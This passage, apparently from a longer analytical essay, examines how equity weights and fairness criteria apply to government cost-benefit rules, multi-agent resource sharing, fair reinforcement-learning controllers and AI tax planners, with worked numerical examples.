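Donald Trump's administration withdrew the 2023 circular and restored the 2003 version, which has no income weights. OMB's list of memoranda dates the withdrawal to 12 February 2025, and Febrizio and colleagues also place it in February. Circular A-94, which covers federal programmes, contained the same formula until 8 April, when *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked that version and restored the one from 1992.

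Agencies had less than a year to use the weights in proposed rules and six weeks to use them in most final rules. Febrizio and colleagues explain that the circular applied to newly proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most final rules only from 1 January 2025. The weights were also optional and needed income data that many agencies lacked, so the American case is better evidence about how to choose a coefficient than about how one affects policy.

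### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Economists often object that taxes and cash payments redistribute income more efficiently than regulations do. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the argument its standard form in 1994. A regulation that costs people more as they earn more discourages earning in the same way as an income tax. If it was chosen for its effect on incomes, it is also likely to be worse at its main purpose, such as preventing accidents at a reasonable cost. The government could instead choose the regulation with the largest unweighted benefit, adjust taxes to produce the same pattern of incomes, and leave everyone better off.

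The weighted test can approve very wasteful regulations. One that costs the richer group $100 million and brings the poorer group $15 million would barely pass. A $100 million tax on the richer group would bring the poorer group $50 million even if half the money were lost to administration and reduced work.

The usual reply is that the transfer may never happen. An agency that drops a regulation cannot order Congress to pay the people who would have gained from it. Traditional analysis has the same problem, since it counts a regulation as worthwhile if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. OMB quotes commenters who wrote that compensation that never arrives is "not much use to those who suffer the negative consequences". They were discussing long-term projects, where compensation is especially unlikely, but the point also holds for a factory worker who loses a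 job next year.

Both sides are partly right. Under OMB's weights, the $50 million transfer scores a gain of about $94 million and the $15 million regulation scores less than $2 million, so an analyst who could choose between them would choose the transfer. The waste comes from leaving the transfer off the list of options. If the transfer is unavailable, the objection is much weaker, but someone still has to decide whether a $15 million benefit to the poorer group is worth a $100 million cost to the richer one.

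### Using the weights in a private agent

A private agent can often transfer cash. An agent that shares out a fund already does this, so the argument from taxes gives it no reason to ignore need. The argument does apply to an agent that helps people by charging them less. Suppose a trip costs a taxi $10 to provide, and the taxi offers it to a poor passenger for $5. If the passenger values the trip at $6, the taxi loses $5 to give the passenger a benefit of $1. Giving the passenger $5 in cash would do five times as much good, provided the taxi could tell who was poor and people could not cheat.

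An agent also has to recalculate the weights as it distributes money. A regulation usually changes each household's income only slightly, so the weights hardly change, but the $900 fund from the earlier example changes incomes a lot. With a national median of $3,000 a month, the starting weights are 2.9 for A, 2.0 for B and 1 for C. If the agent kept these weights fixed, A would get everything, as with the fixed weights earlier. Recalculating them after each dollar gives $650 to A and $250 to B.

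The choice of median doesn't affect that division, because the median cancels out when the agent compares one recipient with another. It does affect how the agent compares recipients with its own revenue. If a dollar of revenue counts as 1 and all the agent's customers earn less than the national median, giving away a dollar always scores higher than keeping it, so the agent would give away even its repair money. If the reference income is instead A's $1,400, A's weight falls to 1 and C's to 0.34, and the agent has no reason to give anything away. A designer who copies the formula without considering the reference income therefore sets the agent's generosity by accident.

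Governments also limit whose welfare counts. HM Treasury counts value to UK residents, and OMB expected that agencies could often focus their main analyses on US citizens and residents. An agent that can pay anyone with a phone has no such limit unless its designer adds one. A person with a hundredth of the reference income has a weight of about 630. If a data error lowers the recorded income to a thousandth of the reference, the weight rises to nearly 16,000, and at a recorded income of zero it is undefined. Agencies rarely meet this problem because they use the median income of a large group. An agent that deals with individuals needs a minimum income for the formula, and that minimum will largely determine how much the poorest people receive.

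In both countries, officials see the weighted total before they decide. An American official in 2024 would also have had the traditional estimate and could have asked why the two differed. An agent that maximises a weighted score acts on it directly. Its designer could have it calculate both the weighted and traditional totals and wait for a person's approval whenever one is positive and the other negative, though this would make the agent less autonomous.

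OMB's number also went through nine peer reviewers and 4,498 public comments, and a newly elected government was able to remove it. People who disagree with a private designer's η may only be able to object by no longer using the agent, and those who receive its money are the least able to stop using it.

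## Software agents that vote on how much need should count

If the people who receive an agent's money set its weights themselves, they would not have to rely on the designer to listen to objections. *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems* (Pitt, Busquets and Riveret, 2013) describes software agents that share a scarce resource and vote after every round on how much need, equality and other claims should count. Agents in earlier research had a simpler choice, between their own gain and the group's, with a coefficient that the designer set.

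### Weighing the group against oneself

Kalenka and Jennings (1999), in *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents*, proposed a principle for choosing actions that would let both the agent and the whole system do well, and tried it on agents that unload lorries at a warehouse. Hogg and Jennings, in *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, wrote the balance as a formula. Agent i scores an action a as

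W_i(a) = λ_self × u_i(a) + λ_soc × Σ u_k(a)

where u_i is the agent's own gain and the sum covers its estimates of what every other agent k gains or loses.

Hogg and Jennings tested the formula in a simulated park where six agents each protect a region from fire. Each agent has one, two or three bulldozers and can ask to borrow more. Borrowing saves land in the borrower's region but leaves the lender's region more exposed to fire. The table gives the borrower's score for a loan that would save it 30 acres, first when the lender can expect to lose 20 acres and then when it can expect to lose 40. The scores leave out delays and refusals. The acreages are invented, but the five settings are the ones Hogg and Jennings used.

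| Setting | λ_self | λ_soc | Lender loses 20 | Lender loses 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 | 0.25 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | −5 |
| Social tendency | 0.25 | 0.75 | −7.5 | −22.5 |
| Selfless | 0 | 1 | −20 | −40 |

An agent asks for the loan if the score is above zero. Only the balanced agent asks when the park as a whole would gain and does not ask when the park would lose.

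Hogg and Jennings averaged their results over 12 random runs with two to six fires each. When all six agents had the same setting, the park lost the least land with balanced agents, followed by social-tendency agents, selfless agents and then the two self-biased settings. Raising the social weight therefore reduced losses up to 0.5 and increased them beyond that. Selfless agents did not ask for help, so they missed bulldozers that others could have spared. The differences shrank when every agent had three bulldozers, enough for one fire.

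The balanced agents' win is not very surprising, because Hogg and Jennings judged the system by the total land lost, which balanced agents try to minimise. The formula has no term for need. An acre counts the same in a region that has lost nothing as in one that has lost nearly everything, so raising λ_soc makes an agent help others more but doesn't direct that help to whoever is worst off. Hogg and Jennings acknowledge that such welfare functions can be unfair to individuals, for example in how they distribute wealth.

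They also replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of the agents with selfish ones. Selfless agents lost out faster than balanced agents, which kept their bulldozers when they would lose too much by lending them. But a few selfish agents in a selfless group improved the result for the whole park, because they borrowed spare bulldozers that would otherwise have sat unused.

In a later version, described in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents* (2001), Hogg and Jennings let agents change their social weight according to how many bulldozers they had and how serious the fire was. In some conditions these agents did almost 50% better than agents with fixed weights. Part of the gain came from speed, because the agents also considered fewer neighbours when time was short.

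### Loyalty and free riders

In *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, Glass and Grosz (2003) gave agents a reason to stay loyal to a team. In their simulation, 12 agents share 400 tasks a week for a year, and outsiders regularly offer them other work that pays more on average. An agent that accepts an outside offer abandons a team task, and the whole team shares the cost.

Each agent keeps a private score of its loyalty, which Glass and Grosz call brownie points. If the team task pays t and the outside offer pays v, staying adds v/t points and leaving subtracts t²/v. With a task worth 50 and an offer worth 100, the agent gains 2 points by staying and loses 25 by leaving. The agent then converts points and expected income to a common scale and weights them with a coefficient between 0 and 1.

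As Glass and Grosz raised the coefficient, agents left for outside work less often and the team earned more from its own tasks. Total income, including pay from outside work, peaked at a coefficient of about 0.3, though nearby values did about as well. At higher values, agents refused outside offers worth more than the team would have lost.

Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002) report the finding on free riders in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*. They used the same loyalty score in teams of 60, mixing agents that had a loyalty coefficient of 0.1 with agents that had none. The agents without loyalty earned slightly more than the loyal ones, because they kept all their outside pay while everyone shared the cost of their leaving. Both kinds earned more as the proportion of loyal agents rose.

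Grosz and colleagues conclude that designers have little incentive to build less responsible agents because the advantage is so small. That may be too optimistic where designs compete on earnings, as Hearn's taxis would.

The best coefficient also depended on how the team punished leaving. It was 0.1 when the team gave reliable agents the better-paid tasks, and 0 when it instead cut an agent's pay according mainly to that agent's own record. Agents could predict the pay cut more accurately, so they probably had less need for a conscience to correct their estimates.

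### Seven claims turned into rankings

Pitt and colleagues work with several principles at once, starting from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. In 1966 Rescher listed seven grounds on which people had claimed a share of goods: equality, need, ability, effort, productive contribution, social usefulness, and supply and demand. He thought each of them inadequate alone. He held that a just division requires working out which claims are legitimate in the situation and reconciling them when they conflict.

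In the simulation, each agent produces some of a resource every round but needs more than it produces. It contributes to a common pool, states a demand and receives an allocation, but can then take more than it was allocated. An agent gains by contributing too little, exaggerating its need or taking too much, but if all agents do this, the pool fails and each has only what it produces.

Pitt and colleagues turn the claims into eight rankings, three of them for equality, and drop ability as irrelevant to the setting. Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in the lecture *Distributive Justice*, list what each one measures:

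| Claim | Measure | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Average allocation so far | Lowest |
| Equality | How often the agent has received anything | Lowest |
| Equality | Satisfaction with past allocations | Lowest |
| Need | Average demand | Lowest |
| Productive contribution | Average amount put into the pool | Highest |
| Effort | Rounds spent in the group | Highest |
| Social usefulness | Rounds spent as head, the agent that runs the allocation | Highest |
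| Supply and demand | Rounds in which the agent took exactly its allocation | Highest |

The lecture's entry for need seems to be reversed. It has the same arrow as equality, which stands for increasing order, so the agent that asks for least appears to go first. This makes some sense as a guard against exaggeration, but it is very different from treating need as a shortfall.

### How the vote works

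This example uses A, B and C from earlier and only two claims, need and contribution. Need has its ordinary meaning here, so A, who is $600 below the basic-needs line, ranks first, B second and C third. Suppose B has contributed most to the pool, then C, then A.

1. Each ranking gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. This is a Borda count, a method normally used in elections.
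2. The head multiplies the points by the weight of each claim and adds them up for each agent.
3. The head serves agents in order of their scores and meets each request in full until the pool is empty.

| Agent | Points for need | Points for contribution | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

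With equal weights the order is B, A, C. If the pool covers two requests, C gets nothing this round.

The agents then vote on the claims. Each puts first the claim that gave it the most points, so A votes for need while B and C vote for contribution. With two candidates, first place is worth 2 points and second place 1. Need gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and contribution gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The average is 4.5, so the weight of need goes down and the weight of contribution goes up. (An agent that got equal points from two claims would split its vote between them.)

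Suppose each vote moves the weights by 0.1 and the rankings stay the same. After two votes the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, C has overtaken A, and the neediest of the three gets nothing.

The points also don't reflect how large a need is. A gets 3 points for being $600 short and would still get 3 for being $2,000 short. A weight on a ranking therefore cannot set how steeply priority rises with the size of a need, as η does in a curved welfare function.

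### Results against simpler rules

Pitt and colleagues ran the full method on random mixtures of agents that kept the rules and agents that broke them. According to the lecture, they compared it with three alternatives: the same claims at fixed weights, random allocation, and a ration that gives every agent an equal share and passes on whatever an agent didn't ask for.

One measure was whether the group survived. An agent's satisfaction rises when it receives at least what it demanded and falls when it doesn't, and the agent leaves for good if its satisfaction stays below a threshold for several rounds in a row. A second measure, for fairness, was the Gini coefficient across the group of each agent's total received divided by its total demanded.

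Only the version with all the claims and voted weights produced a lasting group that benefited rule-keeping agents. It was also fairer than the ration or fixed weights, and these agents preferred to join groups that used it. Single rounds were often rather unfair, because some agents got everything they asked for and others got nothing, but the differences largely evened out over many rounds.

How satisfaction works probably explains some of this. Suppose three agents each ask for 1 unit from a pool of 1.5. Under a ration, each gets half a unit, so all three become less satisfied every round until they leave. A queue fully satisfies one of them each round, and the others can have their turn later. If half a unit had counted as half a success, the ration might have done much better. Random allocation can also satisfy different agents in turn, so it more likely failed because it gives cheats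 as good a chance as anyone else.

The fairness measure relies on each agent's own report of what it needs. If A asks for $600 and B for $200, and each gets half of its request, the Gini coefficient is 0. If B instead asks for $400, twice its true need, and each again gets half, the coefficient is still 0, but B has the full $200 it needs while A is $300 short.

### If agents lie about need

Pitt and colleagues recognise that agents have a reason to misrepresent their needs. Their system has a rule against demanding more than one needs, but nobody can enforce it, because need is internal to the agent and others can discover it only if the agent discloses it or submits to an audit. The lecture lists cheating among the experiment's variables, but this cheating concerns what agents contribute and take, so the good results are little evidence of how the system would perform if agents lied about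 their needs.

Ranking the smallest demand first discourages exaggeration. If the largest demand went first, an agent that doubled its demand would move up the queue and receive twice as much on reaching the front. When the smallest goes first, exaggerating moves it down the queue. But honest agents with large needs also move down. If both told the truth, A, who needs $600, would rank behind B, who needs $200. The method cannot distinguish someone who needs a lot from someone who merely asks for a lot, and people can also learn to fake whatever signs of need an agent looks for.

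Audits would help, but they use up some of the resource the group is sharing. In a related experiment on punishing agents that took too much, Pitt and colleagues had to cap how often the group checked its members. Without a cap, frequent cheating led the agents to use up the whole pool on checks. The best level of checking depended on how honest the agents were, and excessive checks and punishments could ruin a group as easily as cheating could.

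### If a majority votes need down

A lost the vote between need and contribution even though nobody lied. B and C preferred the claim that served them better, as human majorities may when they choose a redistribution rule. Someone with unusual needs, such as a disabled person in a mostly healthy group, will usually be outvoted on how much need should count.

The full method gives A some protection through the equality claims. After several rounds with nothing, A would rank first on average allocation. If C ranked second and B third, and all three claims had equal weight, A would score 2.33, B 2.00 and C 1.67, putting A first overall. However, C would also climb the average-allocation ranking after going without, even though C is already well above the basic-needs line. The equality claims make sure everyone gets a turn, but they help A no more than they would help C. Voters can also reduce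 the weights of these claims.

Even when agents vote, the designer has to decide matters such as which claims they vote on, how to measure those claims and how far one vote can move a weight. If all eight rankings start with the same weight, equality has three eighths of the total and need has one eighth before anyone votes. Pitt and Mertzani call the result objectively fair only if everyone agrees on which claims are legitimate and how they adapt, and that agreement is much of what a designer hoped to get from the vote.

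The designer also decides who belongs to the group. Pitt and colleagues follow the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that successfully managed shared resources such as water and pasture. Two of her principles are that membership has clear boundaries and that those affected by the rules take part in changing them. These principles fit farmers who share a canal, but fit less well when an agent's choices affect outsiders, such as the coffee growers who had no say in what BitBarista's customers bought.

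*Knowledge Management for Self-Organised Resource Allocation* identifies a "fundamental dilemma" in designing systems that modify their own rules to suit changing values. A designer who wants to protect people like A could set a minimum weight for need that no vote can lower. In the example with two claims, A stays ahead of C only while need has more than a third of the total weight, so the designer would have to set the minimum above that, and would again be choosing a coefficient for need.

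## Learning controllers that must be fair to several users

A single controller at a traffic light decides which drivers go first, and the drivers have no say in how much their needs count. Researchers have trained such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a number called a reward after each one. Over many trials, the program adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, to maximize the total reward, called the return.

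Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a junction where four roads meet. At each step the controller chooses which lanes get a green light for the next ten seconds. The usual reward is the negative of the total waiting time, so a controller can do well while cars on a quiet road wait for a very long time. Siddique and colleagues instead gave each road its own return, so every policy produces a list of four returns.

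The designer still has to combine the list into one score. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a delivery company whose controller neglects some addresses because others are easier to serve. When the engineers raise the weights on the neglected addresses, the controller starts to neglect different ones. Like the fixed weights described earlier, these weights don't fall when service to an address improves.

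### The Gini function and the Nash product

The generalized Gini function attaches its weights to ranks. It sorts the users' returns from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights:

G = w₁ × (lowest return) + w₂ × (second lowest) + … + wₙ × (highest), with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

The weights sum to 1. When a neglected address catches up, the largest weight moves to whichever address is now worst off. Siddique and colleagues chose the function because it meets three conditions:

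1. Efficiency: if a change makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, the score rises. The Gini function meets this because all its weights are positive.
2. Impartiality: if two users swap returns, the score stays the same. Sorting the returns guarantees this.
3. Preference for transfers to the worse off: if some of a better-off user's return moves to a worse-off user, and the amount is smaller than the gap between them, the score rises. This follows from the decreasing weights. Economists call it the Pigou-Dalton principle.

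A plain sum meets the first two conditions but not the third. Maximin, which the Gini function approaches as w₁ goes to 1, can fail the first, because it scores (5, 5) and (5, 9) the same.

Suppose policy 1 returns 10 to one user and 2 to the other, and policy 2 returns 6 and 5.

| Rule | Policy 1: (10, 2) | Policy 2: (6, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 12 | 11 |
| Gini, worst-off weight 0.55 | 5.6 | 5.45 |
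| Gini, worst-off weight 0.75 | 4 | 5.25 |
| Maximin | 2 | 5 |
| Nash product | 20 | 30 |

Policy 2 gives the worse-off user 3 more and the better-off user 4 less. It scores higher when w₁ is above 4/7 (about 0.57), because 3w₁ is then greater than 4(1 − w₁). The weight therefore sets a rate of exchange between the two positions. At 0.75, a unit for the worse-off user counts three times as much as a unit for the other, whether the gap between them is 8 or 0.1. A curved welfare function would make this ratio depend on the size of the gap.

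The last row of the table is the product of the returns, known as the Nash product. Maximising it is equivalent to maximising the sum of their logarithms, so it is the curved function with η set to 1, and the designer has no coefficient left to choose. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the right measure. They prove that only the Nash product and its order-preserving rescalings meet four conditions, which include versions of efficiency and impartiality.

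The Gini function fails the condition that only proportional changes matter. Suppose the designer in the example starts recording the second user's return in tens, so that 2 and 5 become 0.2 and 0.5. Policy 2 still has the higher Nash product, by 3 to 2. But policy 1 now has the higher Gini value with a weight of 0.75, by 2.65 to about 1.88, even though what each user gets under each policy hasn't changed.

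The Nash product ignores the units of each user's return. This is attractive when one user's return is in minutes and another's is in megabits, because there is no natural way to say who is worse off. When both are in dollars, ignoring units discards information about who is worse off, which a designer who cares about need wants. For example, the Nash product values doubling a $1,400 income and doubling a $3,000 income equally. It also cannot rank policies if some user gets nothing under every policy, because all policies then score 0.

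Mandal and Gan also measure how much a controller loses while learning, by adding up the gap between its score and the best possible score over all its trials. They show that this loss can grow exponentially with the number of users for the Nash product, while their upper limits on the loss for maximin and the Gini function don't depend on that number. Much of the difference comes from the scale of the score. If each user's return can reach 100, the product for ten users can reach 100 to the tenth power. As a fraction of the largest possible score, their upper limit on the loss for the Nash product grows only in proportion to the number of users.

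### Fair chances or fair outcomes

Suppose a policy flips a coin, giving two users returns of (10, 0) on heads and (0, 10) on tails. With Gini weights of 0.75 on the lower return and 0.25 on the higher, the policy's score depends on whether we average the returns before applying the weights or average the scores afterward. Each user's expected return is 5, and the Gini score of (5, 5) is 5. But each actual outcome leaves one user with nothing and scores 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the average score of the outcomes is 2.5.

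In 2020, Siddique and colleagues judged policies by their expected returns. Fan and colleagues judge them by their outcomes, and object to calling a policy fair if it is unfair every time and evens out only on average. Suppose the alternative to the coin is a policy that gives both users 4.9 for certain. The coin scores higher on expected returns, 5 to 4.9, but the certain policy scores higher on outcomes, 4.9 to 2.5.

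In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond criticised John Harsanyi's theory of social welfare, which judges a lottery by the average value of its outcomes. Diamond argued that if society has one thing to give and two people have equal claims to it, flipping a coin is better than simply handing it to one of them, because the coin gives the other a fair chance. The average doesn't reflect this difference, since flipping the coin and giving the 10 to the same favoured user every time both score 2.5. The philosopher John Broome later explained the lottery's value by saying that an equal chance partly satisfies the loser's claim.

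The opposing argument is that users receive actual returns, not expected ones. After the toss, one user has nothing, and everyone knew beforehand that one of them would. It is also odd for a policy to score 5 when every possible outcome scores 2.5.

A further difficulty is that a policy that is best at the start may no longer be best when it is reassessed partway through. Mark Machina illustrated this in 1989 with a mother who has one treat and two children. She prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. The coin favours Abigail, and Benjamin points out that his mother still prefers a toss to giving it to Abigail, so she should toss again. The mother can answer that Benjamin has had his chance, but then she has to remember the toss. Siddique and colleagues met the same problem in their controllers. They prove that it goes away if the controller maximises long-run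 average reward, provided that it can always get from any lasting situation to any other. Long-run average reward suits a traffic light, which runs indefinitely, much better than a relief fund that pays out once.

Repetition also narrows the gap between the two views. If the same two users face the coin flip every day for 100 days and the designer scores their average daily returns, the score by outcomes rises from 2.5 to about 4.8, because luck mostly evens out. So a designer who judges outcomes also has to choose the period to average over. A driver held up on Monday can go first on Tuesday, but a person who misses a month's rent may lose the flat before the next payment comes.

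### What the choice does to training

Siddique and colleagues prove that a policy without memory can reach the best score if fairness is judged by expected returns and the policy can make random choices. If fairness is judged by actual outcomes, the controller generally has to track what each user has received. Fan and colleagues give the example of a program that buys a household's groceries and should keep a record of whose favourite dessert it bought last week.

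*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) works through a case where one user has already received 10 and the other nothing. The controller can now give 10 to the second user or 5 to each. It scores each option by weighting the smaller amount by 0.75 and the larger by 0.25. If it counts only future payments, giving 10 to the second user scores 2.5 and giving 5 to each scores 5, so it splits the money. If it also counts past payments, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7.5, so the second user should get all the money.

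Memory matters here only if the controller couldn't have known who would be behind. Suppose a coin flip decides which user gets the first 10. If the score is based on actual outcomes, a controller without memory averages at most 7.5, for instance by then giving each user 5, while a controller with memory always scores 10. If the score is based on expected returns, both controllers score 10, because even without memory each user can expect 5 from the coin flip and 5 from the split.

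Choosing between two policies by coin toss can raise the score of the expected returns above that of either policy, as it did with (10, 0) and (0, 10), but it can never raise the average score of the outcomes above that of the better policy.

Judging outcomes rather than expected returns also makes the best policy harder to compute. Fan and colleagues consider a controller that receives items one at a time and must give each to one user. Finding the policy with the highest Nash product then means finding the best division of indivisible goods, and computer scientists have shown that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the best. This holds even when nothing in the environment is random. A fast method does exist for the Nash product of expected returns. Fan and colleagues' algorithm adds each user's past total to an estimate of that user's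 future return and picks the action with the highest combined score. It did substantially better than the best weighted sum in two simulated environments, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

### Tests from 2020 to 2026

The 2020 experiments compared three standard learning algorithms with versions of them trained on the Gini function. The tests covered the junction, a computer network with 16 machines sharing bandwidth, and a conservation programme for two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat. The Gini versions spread returns more equally. In the conservation test they also raised the density of the worse-off species, though the standard versions achieved a higher total. At the junction, the Gini versions increased the average waiting time, but Siddique and colleagues judged the increase to be limited.

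The weights halve at each step up the ranking from worst-off to best-off. With two species, the worse-off one counts twice as much as the other. With 16 machines, the worst-off counts 32,768 times as much as the best-off and has about half of all the weight. The same rule therefore gave a mild preference for the worse-off in the two-species test and something much closer to maximin in the 16-machine test.

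A designer who settles on weights before training has to train again to change them. The two papers from 2026 try to avoid this retraining. Siddique, Li and Cao trained one network to follow whatever weights somebody enters later. They compared a version without memory, one that tracks past rewards, and one that tracks past rewards and also chooses at random. They tested these in the conservation programme, an online shop advertising seven products, and a small grid where the agent gathers gold, gems and stones. Their methods had higher Gini scores than the existing methods they tested, and the version with both memory and randomness generally did best. The method works only where the controller picks from a list of separate actions, and it covers fairness to individuals but not to groups.

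One of their tests used the weight pairs (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) for the two species. The Gini function gives the larger weight to whichever species is worse off, so the first and last pairs define the same objective. Setting the second weight to 0.9 would therefore not give abalone special treatment.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained controller as it is and steer it. A second, smaller network learns to estimate how much each action would add to the Gini score, given what every user has received so far. When the controller runs, the system raises the probability of actions with high estimates. In the conservation programme this gave the most equal densities of any method and the highest minimum. The results were much weaker in a simulated field with four crops, where fairness meant a balanced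 harvest. These are the figures for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm:

| Agent | Total reward | Worst-off crop | Best-off crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the total | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Trained on the total, then steered | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained on the Gini function | 483 | 52 | 203 |

In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment*, the worst-off crop still got almost nothing under the steered agents, which the paper presents as both fair and efficient. Steering the agent towards a different goal also raised the total, so the original agent had probably not learned its own task very well. Training on the Gini function was unreliable too. It helped the worst-off crop with PPO, but with the other two algorithms that crop stayed at 0.05 or below.

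The paper is also inconsistent about whether to judge fairness by chances or by outcomes. It states that a fair controller must maximise the score of expected returns, and criticises Fan and colleagues for averaging the scores of outcomes. Yet the theorem behind its steering method maximises the average score of outcomes, while its conservation test scores average returns. In the coin example those two quantities are 2.5 and 5, so a designer who adopts the method should check which of the two it improves.

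Apart from the drivers and the people using the network, the "users" in these tests are species, crops, minerals and products. The tests show that a controller can learn to balance several totals, but they are weak evidence about how it would treat people who start out with different needs.

### Agents that dislike being ahead or behind

Instead of giving one controller a fair objective, a designer can give every agent in a group some concern for how it compares with the rest. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, did this with a formula from behavioural economics. For agent i in a group of N,

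U_i = r_i − α/(N−1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is the agent's own reward and the sums run over all the other agents. The α term penalizes being behind and the β term penalizes being ahead, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy and guilt. Their strongest results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. Suppose an agent has 6 apples and the other four in its group have 8, 6, 4 and 2. With those weights, the α term subtracts 2.5 because the agent is 2 apples behind one other, and the β term subtracts less than 0.1 because it is a combined 6 apples ahead of two others. Because rewards arrive at different times, the learning agents compared running totals in which older rewards count for less.

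Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two video games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, so each agent does better by letting others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, agents can fine each other.

In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead improved cooperation, provided that enough agents had it, and the penalty for being behind didn't. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind helped most, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined those who picked too fast. Hughes and colleagues explain both results by timing. The damage from greed shows up late, which makes it hard for a learning agent to trace the cause, but the penalty for inequality comes at once.

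The formula responds to relative position and sets no minimum for what each agent should have. With α at 5, an agent with 100 apples loses half its score to the penalty if the other four have 110 each, while five agents with one apple each lose nothing. The formula also rewards levelling down, since an agent that is behind gains 1.25 whenever an agent ahead of it loses an apple but stays ahead. In Harvest that was useful because the agents in front were ahead because they had overpicked. In a group where some agents are ahead because they work harder, the same penalty would give the others a reason to fine them.

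### Why an impartial function can miss need

Impartiality limits what a fair controller can do about poverty. In the earlier example, a $900 fund is divided among A, B and C, who have monthly incomes of $1,400, $1,800 and $3,000. If a user's return is the money the controller pays them, maximizing any Gini function or the Nash product gives each user $300. Swapping A's payment with C's leaves the score unchanged, so A's low income has no effect on the division.

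The principle behind impartiality doesn't require this. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, states it as equal treatment of equals and assumes that the users are identical in all characteristics relevant to the problem. Siddique and colleagues (2020) also say they assume this condition holds. A and C are not equals in the relevant respect, so the principle alone gives no reason to treat them the same. Mandal and Gan build the assumption into their theory by requiring that no acceptable measure depend on which user is which. Their paper opens with the example of vaccine distribution, where they say that vulnerable people are in immediate need and should have priority. Their measure can give that priority only if vulnerability shows up in the returns, for example as worse expected health.

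A designer can include need in the returns by starting each user's total at their income instead of at zero. The Gini function then compares final incomes and gives A $650, B $250 and C nothing, as the curved function did earlier. It is still impartial, because it would treat anyone who started with $1,400 the same way. Controllers that track past rewards already keep a running total for each user, so the change to the program would be small. But *Inference-Time Policy Alignment* sets those totals to zero at the start of every run, so it ignores any disadvantage a user starts with.

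Multiplying A's return by a number is a worse way to favour A. Suppose A and C share $900 and the designer doubles A's return in the calculation. Maximising the Nash product still gives each of them $450. Maximising a Gini function with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 cuts A's payment to $300, because A now counts as better off than A is.

The other approach gives up impartiality and puts extra weight on particular users. Siddique, Li and Cao cite work by Yu and colleagues (2023) and Qian and colleagues (2025) on controllers that favour some users and treat the rest equally. These methods need the weights in advance, so somebody has to decide who qualifies for extra weight, and the weights have to change when a user's circumstances change.

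Putting need into the returns is harder when the controller doesn't hand out money. A traffic light controls how many seconds people wait, but the people on one of its roads may be in need because their incomes are low. The designer could start that road's total with 1,000 seconds of waiting already on it, and the controller would then favour the road until the others had waited about as long. But to choose that number, somebody has to decide how many seconds at a red light make up for a given shortfall in income.

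## AI planners that redistribute income

A planner is an agent that sets rules or transfers for others, as a tax authority does. Two research teams have used reinforcement learning to train planners that redistribute income, but they took their ideas of justice from different sources. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) wrote a formula for a good economy and trained a program to set the taxes that maximised it. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find a rule that people would vote for.

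### Workers who build houses and pay tax

In the AI Economist's simulated economy, workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them, and use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on a skill that never changes. The first version had four workers. Zheng, Trott and colleagues revised the experiments and added groups of ten workers (2021), then published the work in a journal (2022).

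Every action requires effort, and building a house requires ten times as much as taking a step. Each worker tries to maximise its utility, which is the value of its coins on the isoelastic function described earlier, minus its total effort. In the 2021 version η is 0.23, so an extra coin is worth only 1.17 times as much to a worker with half as many coins as another. The workers learn to specialise without being assigned jobs. Low-skilled workers gather and sell materials, and high-skilled workers buy them and build houses.

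A game lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. If four workers pay 100, 10, 6 and 4 coins in tax, each gets 30 back, so the first loses 70 and the last gains 26. The planner can see what everyone owns but not how skilled they are, and it cannot pay one worker more than another.

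Learning happens at two levels. The workers learn how to earn a living under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes raise its score once the workers have responded. This is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. If the planner tries very high rates early, workers may learn that work never pays and stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first. They then raised the maximum rate gradually from 10% to 100%, and made the planner set mostly random rates for a while so that the workers learned to respond to many taxes.

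The method was checked in a simpler economy of 100 workers who each decide only how much to work. The economist Emmanuel Saez had already derived a formula for the best tax rates in such an economy, and the planner arrived at nearly the same rates.

### Two definitions of a good economy

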